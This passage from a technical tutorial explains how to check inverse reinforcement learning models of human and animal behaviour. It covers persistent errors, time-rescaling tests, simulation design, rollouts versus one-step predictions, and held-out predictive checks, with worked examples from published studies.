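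Path length divided by the shortest possible length is useful when trips differ in distance. If every trip has the same start and destination, the average ratio is the average length divided by a constant, so a model with a fitted penalty per step matches it. The analyst can use data from many different trips to check whether the ratio is high in particular layouts.

Suppose a pond lies between a gate and a café. The left path takes 12 steps but starts by heading away from the café, while the right path takes 20 but starts towards it. With a reward of −1 per step, a maximum-entropy model makes the left path about 3,000 times as probable as the right. If most people go right, they may be planning only a few steps ahead. Oyama cites earlier work that used a discount factor to model such short-sighted choices among drivers in extreme congestion after a disaster.

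A reward on the existing states can hide the problem here. A bonus for being on the right-hand path would reproduce the outward trips and suggest that people enjoy the view there. Return trips can help distinguish the two explanations. If the left-hand path is the one that starts towards the gate from the café, short-sighted walkers will return on the left, whereas people who like the view will return on the right.

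### Errors that persist

Both common choice rules assume that people with the same reward who are in the same state behave alike, whatever they did before. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who has taken route A to work for four days although route B is shorter. If the reward is known, the standard model still predicts with high confidence that they will take route B on day five. But people have habits and consistent biases, so an error on Monday makes the same error on Tuesday more likely.

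Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies, with better policies more probable. It assumes that each person sticks to one policy, so observing a few actions helps to predict later ones. They tested it on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game about cooking and delivering soup. In all three kitchen layouts, the standard model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate a separate set of human recordings, even though the new model adapted to each player within an episode lasting under three minutes. In some states that they reached several times, players repeated the same poor action, while the standard model kept predicting a different one.

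This is good evidence that errors persist, but the comparison took the reward as given. In IRL the analyst fits the reward, and the fitted reward can account for some persistent errors. If one person always takes route A, a bonus for route A also explains the data. The analyst can detect persistence when different people repeat different errors, as with the counts by person in the playground example.

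Within a trajectory, the analyst can count how often a person makes the same choice when they return to the same state. Laidlaw and Dragan simulated apple pickers who walk back and forth around an obstacle. Each picker has a usual direction, which they take on 50% to 100% of trips. If a picker takes the usual direction 90% of the time, two trips agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A model that assigns both directions equal value and has independent noise predicts 0.5. If half the pickers prefer left and half prefer right, adding a bonus for one side would raise the predicted agreement, but the model would no longer predict an even split between the sides.

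Their results also show why an analyst should count reversals separately. The policy model made better predictions than the standard model even for pickers who chose a direction at random. The standard model gave these pickers some chance of turning round at each step, but they never turned round halfway.

Independent noise also makes errors accumulate with the number of decisions. A driver with a 5% chance of a wrong turn at each junction completes a route with 2 junctions without error 90% of the time, and one with 10 junctions only 60% of the time. Real errors may come mostly from a few drivers who do not know the area, in which case most drivers complete both routes without error. The analyst can compare the observed and simulated shares of error-free trips on routes with few and many junctions. The simulated shares also depend on the choice rule, as in the earlier example of three equally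 rewarding paths.

### Memory and changing goals

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) simulates an agent that walks towards a goal and gets more frustrated each time it hits a barrier, which a hidden counter records. After $c$ barriers it gives up with probability $0.15c$, up to a maximum of 0.9. If it makes this decision once per barrier, it gives up after 2.9 barriers on average, and after the first barrier 15% of the time. A memoryless rule with the same average would give up after the first barrier 34% of the time.

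Sheng and colleagues compared several methods on this task and found that their own, which uses a recurrent neural network to summarise the past, best predicted held-out actions. The earlier method of Zhu and colleagues, in which switches between goals don't depend on the past, came close. Most steps happen far from a switch, so a model that is wrong about when the agent gives up may lose little predictive accuracy. Counting the barriers before the agent gives up tests that part of the model directly.

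For real animals, the analyst has to guess what the state should contain. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and was choosing correctly 75% of the time. The researchers included the choices and outcomes of recent trials in the state, and a single-reward model predicted held-out choices best with three trials of history, which gives 64 possible states. Longer histories predicted worse because each added trial quadruples the number of states, leaving too little data for each one.

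A suitable statistic for this task is the difference between how often a mouse switches spouts after a failure and after a success. If the state omits the last outcome, the model predicts no systematic difference, whatever its reward function. But Zhu and colleagues found that mice exploiting what they had learned tended to stay after a success and switch after a failure.

An analyst can use the order of visits to test whether the goal changes. In the maze data from the previous section, Zhu and colleagues estimated that mice were more likely to switch from seeking water to going home than the other way round. A model with one fixed reward and location as the only state gives a mouse at the entrance the same chance of going to the water next whether or not it has already drunk. The analyst can therefore compare how often mice at the entrance went to the water next, before and after their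 first drink. A difference could mean that the reward changed, or that one fixed reward depends on thirst, which the state omits. Behaviour alone may not distinguish these explanations, because a model with thirst in the state and a model with two rewards can predict the same sequence.

The maze also limited mice to one drink of water every 90 seconds, so the port was worth less just after a drink. Location alone can't represent this rule. One earlier method adds history by using pairs of locations as states, which turns 127 locations into 16,129 states. Sheng and colleagues' network avoids that growth and reached a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, against −0.73 for the earlier method. The better prediction suggests that the network captured something useful about the past, but doesn't show that the 90-second rule is the reason. Checking the intervals between visits to the port would test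 for the rule more specifically.

### Checking seconds instead of steps

If one step in the model is a move from one junction to the next, the model predicts the order of junctions but not how long the moves take, so a check on the number of seconds between drinks cannot test it. An analyst could add dwell times (the times mice spent at each location) to the simulated moves by drawing them from the data, but these would match the observed dwell times by construction. If a step is a fixed length of time, such as half a second, the model does predict timing in seconds, but a stationary policy again gives geometric dwell times.

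A model in continuous time specifies a rate $\lambda(t)$, the chance per second that the person leaves, given that they are still there. The rate may change during the stay. To test it, the analyst adds up the rate over each stay of length $d$:

$$\Lambda = \int_0^d \lambda(t)\,dt.$$

If the model is correct, the values of $\Lambda$ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, no matter how the rate varies. The transformed values $1 - e^{-\Lambda}$ are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is what the time-rescaling test checks. The test puts long and short stays on a common scale, so the analyst can pool stays at places with quite different rates.

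Suppose the model has a constant rate of 0.1 per second, but every observed stay lasts between 8 and 12 seconds. The values of $\Lambda$ then lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the transformed values lie between 0.55 and 0.70 and the rest of the range is empty. The average of $\Lambda$ is uninformative, because fitting a constant rate to completed stays makes it exactly 1. Standard tables for uniformity tests assume a known rate, so when the rate is fitted, tests that use them reject too rarely and the p-value needs recalibrating.

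Potter, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset*, used time-rescaling to check a model of event times rather than rewards. They modelled when aggressive behaviour began in 70 young psychiatric inpatients with autism, observed for 497 hours. In the model, each onset temporarily raises the rate of further onsets. Each onset triggered an estimated 0.90 others on average when the researchers assumed that all patients were alike, and 0.74 when they let patients differ. Because triggered onsets can trigger more, this lowers the expected number of further onsets that one onset leads to, directly or indirectly, from about 9 to 3. The tests of fit favoured the version in which patients differ.

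One patient accounted for about a quarter of the onsets, so part of the apparent memory in the pooled data came from differences between people. An analyst who finds clustered events in an IRL data set should therefore measure the clustering within each person before adding memory to the state. When a recording starts midway through an episode, earlier events can also affect what happens in it. Potter and colleagues added a separate starting rate to allow for this.

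### Flies, newts and silkmoths

In *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*, Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and recorded trajectories on several of these statistics. Their simulator imitates recorded movement and earns a reward for reaching a target. The researchers set this reward rather than inferring it, but an analyst would compare trajectories from an IRL model in the same way.

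The recordings covered pairs of male flies and of male newts pursuing a female, single silkmoths moving towards an odour, and artificial predators chasing prey. The study compared three main methods: DQAAS, which learns to choose the actions in the recordings; DQDIL, which gets a penalty for straying from a recorded trajectory; and DQDIL pretrained on the recordings.

The researchers measured the gap between smoothed distributions of the real and simulated values for path length and duration. They also used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to align two trajectories and then sums the distances between the aligned points.

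| Data | Episodes | Path length | Duration | Time-warping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial agents | 500 | All methods much too short | DQDIL closer than its pre-trained version | Similar for all |
| Flies | 107 | No reliable difference | DQAAS closest | DQAAS closest |
| Newts | 280 | No reliable difference | DQDIL closest | No reliable difference |
| Silkmoths | 60 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

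(The paper's discussion gives 240 silkmoth episodes, but its methods section gives 60.)

For flies, the duration gap was 0.53 for DQAAS, 0.71 for pre-trained DQDIL and 0.84 for DQDIL. The path length gaps, between 0.26 and 0.41, did not separate the methods. For newts, only duration separated the methods, probably because newts often stop. Standing still adds nothing to path length, and time warping can match a long pause to a short one with almost no penalty, so of these three measures only duration is sensitive to pauses.

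The time limit is another possible explanation for the newt result. The researchers cut long recordings to 50 seconds, and the simulation also stops at 50 seconds. Recorded episodes average 43 seconds, so a simulated male that never reaches the female would still have a typical duration, and DQDIL did reach the female less often. Comparing the share of recorded and simulated episodes that hit the limit, and then the durations of the rest, would show how much of the agreement comes from the limit.

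For silkmoths, two analyses of the same measures gave different results. DQDIL had the smallest gaps between distributions. Its 95% interval for the path-length gap was 0.95 to 1.23, against 1.46 to 1.63 for DQAAS. But direct comparisons between the methods showed no reliable difference, and Fujii and colleagues concluded that the three were indistinguishable. A gap between whole distributions can reflect differences in shape that a comparison of typical values misses, so an analyst should decide beforehand which kind of difference matters.

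DQDIL's training penalty is based on the time-warping distance, so this distance is also partly a matched statistic for DQDIL. DQAAS still did better on it for flies, which is more convincing than a better result for DQDIL would have been.

As with the meerkat maps, judging whether a simulator is good enough would require computing the gaps for data sets simulated from the fitted model, here with only 10 episodes each for the flies and newts. The simulated animals also took a random action half the time during testing, a rate the researchers set by hand. This independent noise at every step directly affects path length and duration, so a mismatch in either could come from this setting instead of from what the simulator learned.

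## Simulating the comparison trajectories

Every predictive check involves choices like the rate of random actions in the fly and newt simulations. These choices determine what counts as a repeat of the study, and therefore what the p-value means.

### Start states, maps and time limits

The simplest scheme is to simulate one trajectory for each observed one, with the same start state, map, goal and time limit. HDDM's *Posterior Predictive Checks*, a tutorial for software that models decision times, follows this scheme. By default, the software takes 500 posterior draws, simulates one data set from each, and gives the simulated trials the same trial numbers as the real ones. The analyst can therefore pair each simulated trial with anything recorded on the real one, such as a brain measurement. With park walks, the analyst could pair each simulated walk with the weather on the day of the real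 one.

Letting the start states vary between simulated data sets can hide a misfit. Suppose 100 people walk to a café, 50 from each of two gates. Walks from the north gate average 10 steps in the shade and walks from the south gate average 30, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, and the reward has no feature for shade. If the analyst keeps 50 walks per gate, the overall average has a standard deviation of 0.2 across simulated data sets. If each simulated walker picks a gate at random, that standard deviation rises to about 1.02. An observed average one step above the model's is five standard deviations away with fixed starts but only about one with random starts. Most IRL models aren't meant to explain where people start, so there is rarely a reason to accept the extra noise.

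It is less obvious how many trajectories to simulate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) modelled people playing a street-crossing game. Each person played two 20-minute sessions and made between 85 and 146 attempts. A faithful simulation would fix the playing time at 40 minutes and let the number of attempts vary. This would hardly affect averages per attempt, but it would affect the total number of collisions.

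If every simulated trajectory has a fixed horizon equal to the observed trajectory's length, all the simulated path lengths tie with the observed one. The usual p-value formula counts simulated values "at least as large" as the observed value, so it gives 1, which looks like an extreme misfit. Counting each tie as one half gives 0.5, which is no more informative. The simulation should stop where the real episode would have stopped, whether at the goal, at a collision or at the time limit.

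The limit must also be in the same units as the game's own limit. In the crossing game, waiting takes 0.1 seconds and a move takes 0.4, so the 30-second limit allows 75 to 300 steps. A limit of 100 steps would cut off players who mostly wait and give extra time to those who mostly move.

### The same people or new ones

When each person has their own reward weights, the analyst can simulate the same people again or draw new people from the fitted population. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* simulated the same people again, using each participant's own parameters from each posterior draw.

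Suppose half the visitors to a park cross the grass on about 20% of their walks and half on about 80%, and the analyst has many walks for each visitor. The model assumes that the weights visitors place on grass follow a normal distribution. Simulating the same visitors will reproduce the two groups anyway, because each person's walks determine that person's weight. Only simulating new visitors tests the assumed distribution, because about a third of the visitors drawn from it will cross the grass on 35% to 65% of their walks, which no real visitor does.

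Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, used both kinds of simulation. Their simulator, which doesn't use IRL, models how people respond to phone messages suggesting physical activity. To validate it, they simulated 100 trajectories for each of the 28 people in the fitting data. The 95% simulation intervals contained 89.9% of the observed step counts and 92.7% of the weekly ratings of how people felt about exercise. To plan a trial with 75 participants, they drew 75 simulated participants with replacement from the same 28 fitted models.

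The good coverage offers limited support for that second use, since new participants may not resemble any of the 28. The coverage is also good partly because the simulator generates its random variation from the fitted models' errors, which makes the spread of the simulated values follow the spread in the data.

Hidden states raise the same problem within one person's record. In *Dynamic noise estimation*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) modelled people who sometimes lapse into random choices. To simulate a participant, they reused the lapse probabilities inferred for each trial of the real data, so the simulated accuracy drops at about the same trials as the real accuracy. This tests how well the model describes behaviour during a lapse, but testing whether it predicts when lapses happen would require simulating new lapses from the fitted switching probabilities. The same applies to IRL models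 in which the reward depends on a hidden state, such as "thirsty" or "tired".

### Posterior draws or one fitted reward

Li and colleagues simulated each participant repeatedly from a single maximum-likelihood fit. A p-value from these simulations is the probability that a person with exactly those parameters would produce a statistic at least as large as the observed one. If the parameters are drawn from the posterior instead, the p-value averages this probability over all the parameter values that are plausible given the data.

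Simulating trajectories from posterior draws gives a statistic a wider spread than simulating them all from a single fit. If the fitted features explain half of the statistic's variance ($R^2 = 0.5$), its simulated standard deviation is about 1.22 times as large as under the single fit. A z-score of 2.0 from the single fit then becomes 1.63, and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.023 to 0.051.

All trajectories in a simulated data set need to share one posterior draw. If each trajectory gets its own draw, the posterior uncertainty averages out over the trajectories, and the spread across data sets shrinks almost to what a single fitted model would give.

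Passing the check is weak evidence that the posterior is right. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warns that an approximate posterior that has collapsed onto the maximum-likelihood estimate might pass perfectly. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a failure could come from inaccurate inference or from a model that cannot produce the data. To tell which, the analyst can simulate data from a known reward, fit the model to them in the usual way, and run the same check. If that check also fails, the fitting is at fault.

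Neural reward models usually come without a posterior. Kim and colleagues trained most of their models three times with different random seeds. Differences between seeds reflect the randomness of training, but not the uncertainty from limited data. Refitting to resampled episodes would capture that uncertainty, but one fit of their main model took up to 75 hours per participant in the crossing game.

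### Cut-offs, gaps and exclusions

The simulated data should go through the same cleaning as the real data. In the lawn example, none of the 100 real walks reached 16 steps, although the model would produce such a data set only about once in 17,000 tries. If the analyst had earlier thrown out walks of 16 steps or more as recording faults, the analyst could learn nothing about the walkers from that result. The analyst should then discard such walks from the simulations too, and keep simulating until 100 remain.

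Excluding whole participants works the same way. Of the 43 people who completed the main phase of their study, Liu and colleagues excluded 8 for missing data and 7 more because their ratings of exercise were persistently near the top of the scale. If the study were repeated, anyone with such ratings would also be excluded, so a simulated participant who meets this criterion should be replaced.

Missing data can depend on behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, the probability that a simulated person skips a survey depends on how useful they find the app. Copying the gaps from the real record would be simpler, but it would delete answers from simulated weeks in which the person had no reason to skip. The simulator does not fully reproduce delays in receiving data.

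The study by Kim and colleagues has two mismatches of this kind. They removed the waiting before the first move from the training episodes but not from the evaluation episodes, so their models may wait too little for that reason alone. In their highway game, real drivers could not control the car for one step during a lane change, but simulated drivers could. This could affect the 6.6% of steps that are lane changes.

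### How many data sets to simulate

A p-value from $J$ simulated data sets has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{J}}.$$

With 1,000 simulated data sets and a p-value of 0.05, the standard error from simulation is about 0.007, so running the simulation again would usually give a p-value between 0.036 and 0.064. With 100 data sets the standard error is 0.022, which is too large to tell 0.05 from 0.02. Successive draws from a Markov chain are correlated, which can make the error larger. Spacing the draws out reduces this correlation.

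If none of 1,000 simulated data sets reaches the observed value, the p-value isn't zero. A common convention adds one to both the count and the total, which gives an estimate of 1/1,001, but the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.003. Small p-values need many more simulations, about 100,000 to estimate a p-value of 0.001 with a standard error of 10% of its value.

Simulating more data sets reduces only simulation error. Making each data set larger than the observed one is a mistake, because the statistic then varies too little between data sets and a correct model looks wrong.

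### One-step predictions and rollouts

So far the model has chosen every action from start to finish, so each simulated trajectory is a rollout. The alternative is one-step prediction, which places the model in each state the person reached and compares its predicted action with what the person did next. One-step prediction tests the model's choice of action in those states, while a rollout also tests which states the model's choices lead to.

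Small errors can accumulate in a rollout. Suppose people never step in front of a car, but a model does so with 1% probability at each step near traffic. Its one-step predictions look excellent, but after 50 such steps about 39% of its rollouts will have ended in a collision. Errors can also carry the model into states that no person visited, where its policy has had little data to learn from.

The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as the simulation gets longer. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compares two ways of training a model of a robot's movement. The first model learns to predict the next state from the real current state, and the second learns from longer sequences of its own predictions. The first was slightly better one step ahead on short stretches of data. After 368 steps, its error was 5.9 times as large as the second's, and it did worse on all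 ten recordings. These are models of physics, but errors accumulate in the same way in models of choice.

One-step log loss (the average negative log-probability of the person's action) can also worsen while rollouts match people about as well as before. When Kim and colleagues trained one component of their model for much longer, its log loss rose from 1.50 to 2.20, but in rollouts the average distance between the model's rates and people's changed by no more than 0.009 for any of the five rates they compared, such as success and doing nothing. Log loss heavily penalises giving a tiny probability to something a person did, even if this happens too rarely to affect those distances much.

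An analyst can also get a p-value from one-step predictions by keeping the recorded states and redrawing only the actions. The redrawn actions don't form a trajectory, because each recorded state followed from the person's actual actions. But if the model is correct, the count of an action among the redraws will have about the right mean and spread over many steps.

### Pedestrians and drivers

Kim and colleagues provide both kinds of comparison for 52 people in the crossing game and 47 in the highway game, with a separate model for each person. In the crossing game, players had to reach the top of a map. They could move in four directions or do nothing, and a collision ended the attempt. In the highway game, players tried to overtake every car on a three-lane road before running out of fuel.

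SC-AIRL builds on standard adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together. In the standard method, a classifier built from the reward learns to distinguish people's steps from the policy's, while the policy learns to collect the reward, planning with rewards to the end of the episode. SC-AIRL instead has four policies that share one reward but sum it over different numbers of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 for pedestrians, and 12 to 24 for drivers). Each policy uses a learned estimate of the value of everything after those steps. Another network mixes the four policies according to the current state, so the planning horizon can vary from moment to moment.

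The six comparison models include two simplified versions of SC-AIRL, one that uses a single planning depth and one that fixes the mixture at the start of each episode. GAIL and Option-GAIL use a classifier to imitate people but learn no reward. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the next action. The sixth model is a rule based on the time to collision with a car.

All scores come from maps and traffic scenarios withheld from training (8 of 40 for pedestrians and 4 of 22 for drivers). The researchers ran 200 rollouts per pedestrian and 150 per driver, and compared the rates with those in each person's own eight episodes. In the table, accuracy is the share of steps on which the model's most likely action was correct. The gaps are average absolute differences between a person's rate and the model's rate in rollouts. The outcome is success for pedestrians and overtaking every car for drivers.

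| Model | Pedestrian accuracy | Action gap | Outcome gap | Driver accuracy | Action gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | 0.485 | 0.028 | 0.514 | 0.794 | 0.021 | 0.146 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.689 | 0.024 | 0.190 | 0.794 | 0.023 | 0.141 |
| GAIL | 0.460 | 0.093 | 0.506 | 0.611 | 0.074 | 0.146 |
| Option-GAIL | 0.363 | 0.119 | 0.507 | 0.172 | 0.264 | 0.147 |
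| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.066 | 0.280 | 0.629 | 0.031 | 0.123 |
| Single planning depth | 0.610 | 0.037 | 0.191 | 0.654 | 0.034 | 0.131 |
| Mixture fixed per episode | 0.617 | 0.045 | 0.188 | 0.675 | 0.028 | 0.128 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.033 | 0.178 | 0.718 | 0.024 | 0.119 |

Among the models that learn a reward, SC-AIRL is best on every measure in the table, but its one-step predictions are still poor. Drivers left the controls alone on 79.4% of the withheld steps, so always predicting "do nothing" would beat its 71.8% accuracy. For pedestrians, its log loss is 1.58, barely better than the 1.61 from assigning equal probability to all five actions. Standard adversarial IRL scores 15.67, and most of SC-AIRL's improvement over it comes from no longer assigning near-zero probability to actions people took.

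The observed pedestrians did nothing on 39.1% of steps. In rollouts, standard adversarial IRL did nothing 15.5 percentage points less often than that, and SC-AIRL reduced the shortfall to 4.9 points. The pedestrian rewards learned by the two models have a correlation of about 0.75, close to the 0.80 between separate training runs of SC-AIRL. This suggests that much of the shortfall came from the assumption about planning, not from the reward.

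The time-to-collision rule shows why comparing action rates is not enough. Its action rates for pedestrians differed from people's by a mean of only 0.028, but it succeeded in about 0.5% of attempts, compared with 51.9% for people. It waited and moved at the wrong moments, and almost every attempt ended in a collision. A check on action rates alone would have favoured it over SC-AIRL.

The way a policy picks its actions can change whether it does better or worse than people. Behavioural cloning's success rate was 13.6 points below people's when it sampled actions from its predicted probabilities, but 7.5 points above when it always took the most likely action. Sampling is correct for a predictive check because the randomness is part of the model.

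### Turning the gaps into a predictive check

These gaps are distances between rates, not posterior predictive p-values. Like the distances between visitation maps, they need to be compared with the value a correct model would produce. For pedestrian success, Kim and colleagues report that even a model with each person's true success rate would have an average gap of 0.122, because each person made only eight real attempts. They therefore do not interpret differences in this gap as differences between models.

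The highway outcome needs a similar reference. Drivers overtook every car in 14.6% of episodes, so a model that never did so would have a gap of 0.146. If all drivers had the same true rate, a correct model would have a gap of about 0.10. SC-AIRL's gap of 0.119 lies between these values, but the range is so narrow that the measure can hardly separate good models from useless ones.

Keeping the sign of the gap helps because chance differences then cancel across people. For a correct model, the average signed gap in pedestrian success would have a standard deviation of at most about 2.5 percentage points. Pedestrians simulated with SC-AIRL succeeded 7.8 points more often than people, a gap of about three standard deviations, and those simulated with standard adversarial IRL succeeded 27.0 points more often. These gaps may come from the bonus for success and the penalty for collisions that the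 researchers added during training, rather than from the learned reward itself.

For a proper check, each simulated data set should contain eight attempts for each of the 52 people, one on each withheld map. The analyst would compute the overall success rate in every data set and find where the observed 51.9% falls among the simulated rates. The existing 200 rollouts per person would make only 25 such data sets. A thousand would need 8,000 rollouts per person, or at most 2.4 million steps, whereas training one person's model takes more than 10 million. Accounting for uncertainty about the reward would require the most computation, since each data set should come from a different posterior draw or, failing that, from a model refitted to resampled episodes.

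## Checking against held-out people, places and trajectories

Most of the checks so far reuse the trajectories used to fit the reward, so they understate any misfit. Kim and colleagues avoided this by testing on withheld maps. Two groups of statisticians independently turned the same idea into a check with a p-value, which Moran and colleagues call the holdout predictive check and Li and Huggins call the single split predictive check.

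1. Divide the trajectories into a fitting set and a held-out set.
2. Fit the IRL model to the fitting set alone and draw reward weights from that posterior.
3. For each draw, simulate a data set the size of the held-out set, with the held-out start states and maps.
4. Compute the p-value as in the ordinary check, with the held-out value in place of the observed one.

The analyst can check any number of statistics with one posterior, but must be able to compute each statistic on part of the data. For example, the number of route changes over 40 consecutive days is not meaningful for 20 days selected at random, so for this statistic the analyst should hold out a block of consecutive days.

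The check is calibrated in large samples because the simulations include both sources of random error in the model's prediction of the held-out average. One is sampling variation in the held-out trajectories, which the simulations include by drawing a fresh data set each time. The other is sampling variation in the fitting set, which they include by drawing the weights from the posterior. Because the two sets are independent, the model can't fit the chance variation in the held-out trajectories, so the z-score has a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the statistic's R-squared with the fitted features.

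This argument depends on using the posterior draws in step 2. If the analyst instead simulates from a single best estimate, with half the data in each set, a nominal 5% test on a fitted feature rejects a correct model 17% of the time. Holding out only a fifth of the data lowers this to 8%. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) states more generally that the held-out set must be small relative to the fitting set when the parameters are fixed, but the two can be similar in size when the parameters are drawn from the posterior. For a neural reward with no posterior, the analyst therefore needs to use a small held-out set or refit the reward to resampled episodes.

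### A Gaussian model and Cauchy data

Moran and colleagues checked a normal model with known variance $\sigma^2$, using the sample mean as the discrepancy statistic. In large samples, the ordinary p-value stays at 0.5 whether the data come from the normal model or a Cauchy distribution, so recalibrating it cannot detect the misfit. The held-out check does reject the model when the data are Cauchy.

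If the model is right, the difference between the means of two sets of $n$ observations has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. If the observations are Cauchy instead, each mean is as variable as a single observation, so the spread of the difference stays the same as $n$ grows. With $\sigma = 1$, a Cauchy scale of 1 and $n = 100$, the check rejects the model when the means differ by more than about 0.28, which happens 91% of the time with Cauchy data. With $n = 10{,}000$, the limit is 0.028, and Cauchy data exceed it 99% of the time.

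This result gives limited support for using matched statistics. The check rejected the model only because the mean varied too much from sample to sample, and many wrong models err in the other direction.

### Why a matched feature usually stays uninformative

Li and Huggins worked out what happens in general. If the model cannot match a statistic's true average, the held-out check rejects with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. If it can, the probability that a two-sided test at level $\alpha$ rejects approaches

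$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\rho}\right), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{q\,\sigma_\circ^2 + (1-q)\,u_\circ^2}{q\,\sigma^2 + (1-q)\,u^2}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is its lower quantile (−1.96 for a 5% test) and $q$ is the share of the data used for fitting. The variance of the statistic, per trajectory, is $\sigma_\circ^2$ in reality and $\sigma^2$ under the model. Fitting to a limited sample also makes the model's predicted average vary. On the same scale, the real variance of that average is $u_\circ^2$, and the variance implied by the posterior is $u^2$. So $\rho$ is the ratio of true to modelled spread, and sample size no longer appears in the formula.

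For a matched feature in maximum-entropy IRL, with a weak prior, this simplifies. The fitted model's average is the fitting set's own average, so $u_\circ = \sigma_\circ$ and $u = \sigma$. The split share then cancels, leaving

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_\circ}{\sigma}.$$

Real waits at the kerb have a standard deviation of 2 seconds and the model's have one of 9.49 seconds, so $\rho = 0.21$. With 25 people in each half, the check would accept a difference of up to about 5.3 seconds between the predicted and held-out mean waits. Real halves differ by about 0.6 seconds, so the difference would have to be more than nine standard deviations for the check to reject the model. A held-out check on mean waiting time therefore practically never rejects this model, although it would reject a correct one 5% of the time. Collecting data from more people would not help.

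When the data are more variable than the model, the check has some power, but that power still doesn't grow with the sample size. It rejects 33% of the time at $\rho = 2$ and 51% at $\rho = 3$. Li and Huggins's data on flight delays from New York airports show this with the same kind of model as in the kerb example. They fitted a geometric distribution to the minutes of delay beyond 15 and checked the reciprocal of the mean delay, which the fit matches. On subsets of 500 to 5,000 flights, the ordinary check never rejected. The held-out check rejected about half the time at every size, which for a 5% test implies delays about three times as spread out as the model allows.

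They also reanalysed Newcomb's speed-of-light data. For the standard deviation, which the normal model fits, the two-sided p-value was 0.944 in the ordinary check and below 0.001 in the held-out one. The data have a heavy lower tail, and the halves would disagree if a few extreme values fell mostly in one of them. Another random split might not have produced that disagreement. The ordinary check also detected the problem when the statistic was the 5th percentile, with a p-value of 0.004. In the kerb example, too, changing the statistic to the number of early crossings helps far more than holding out half the people.

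### Choosing what to hold out

Trajectories held out at random come from the same people, gates and maps as the training trajectories. Checking a matched feature on them is therefore calibrated, but uninformative except about the feature's spread. The analyst can learn more by holding out something the model has to generalise to, such as all the trajectories from some people, gates or maps.

**People.** Return to the 20 people who each walked to the playground five times, 16 always on gravel and 4 always across the grass. The refitted model reproduces the 80/20 split. If the analyst holds out 50 of the 100 walks at random, the two halves differ about as much as independent walks would, and the check rejects about 5% of the time. Now hold out 10 of the 20 people instead. The variance between people is five times what the model predicts, so $\rho = \sqrt5$, and with many such people the check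 would reject 38% of the time. With only these 20, it rejects unless two of the four grass-crossers land in each half, which makes 58% of the possible splits. (The ordinary check on how consistently each person behaves was much more powerful.)

When a model gives each person their own weights, the held-out data can be whole people or part of each person's data. Li and Huggins, who treat the general case of grouped data, recommend holding out whole groups to test the assumed distribution of groups, and part of every group to test the model within groups. In their simulations with eight observations per group, the model assumed that group means were normally distributed when the true distribution was skewed. Holding out whole groups detected this far more often than the ordinary posterior predictive check did. When the fault was more variation within groups than the model assumed, the ordinary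 check detected it more often than any of the splits did.

**Places.** Suppose the walker to the café doesn't mind grass but dislikes climbing the low fence round the lawn. At the usual gate every crossing has 4 steps on grass, so a weight of −0.76 per step reproduces the 29 crossings in 40 walks. At another gate the choice is again between 6 steps and 10, but the short way has only 2 steps on grass, so the fitted model expects 36.9 crossings in 40 walks. The walker dislikes the fence as much as before and still crosses about 29 times. Allowing for uncertainty about the weight, the z-score is about −4.5. Both gates are checked with the same statistic, the number of steps on grass, but the analyst matched it only at the first.

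A new place tests a reward only if the reward applies there. A weight on grass applies to any map with grass, but weights learned for individual states can't inform predictions on a map of new states. The fitting data must also constrain the weights that matter in the new place. If nobody in the fitting set had to choose between grass and stairs, the prediction for a map with stairs relies on the prior.

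Li and Huggins fitted a more flexible model to the flight delays, with terms for month, weekday and distance. The p-value for the same statistic was 0.132 in the ordinary check and 0.626 when they held out flights from throughout the year. When they fitted the model to the earlier half of the data and held out the later half, the p-value fell below 0.001. An analyst who wants to predict next month's walks should therefore hold out the most recent walks.

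A reward that describes the fitting data well can still fail any of these tests, because the new people may want different things or the walker's tastes may have changed since spring. Such a failure is still useful information for anyone who plans to apply the reward elsewhere.

### What the split costs

For statistics the fit hasn't matched, holding out data is an alternative to recalibrating the ordinary check, and the two are easy to compare in large samples. Let the statistic be an average over $n$ trajectories with R-squared 0.5. Let $\delta$ be the gap between its true average and its average under the best-fitting weights, in units of the full-data standard error $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

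The ordinary check divides a gap with variance $1 - R^2 = 0.5$ by a simulated standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+R^2} = 1.22$. Recalibration divides the same gap by its actual standard deviation, 0.71. When half the data is used for fitting and half is held out, the variances from sampling noise and parameter estimation error both double, so the held-out check divides by $\sqrt{2(1+R^2)} = 1.73$. The table gives the share of two-sided 5% tests that reject.

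| Check | $\delta = 1.5$ | $\delta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all data | 10% | 80% |
| Held-out, half and half | 14% | 41% |
| Recalibrated, all data | 56% | 99% |

These figures assume that the statistic is approximately normal, the prior is weak, and the held-out trajectories come from the same conditions as the rest. They also assume that the model is wrong only about the average and predicts the variances and covariances correctly.

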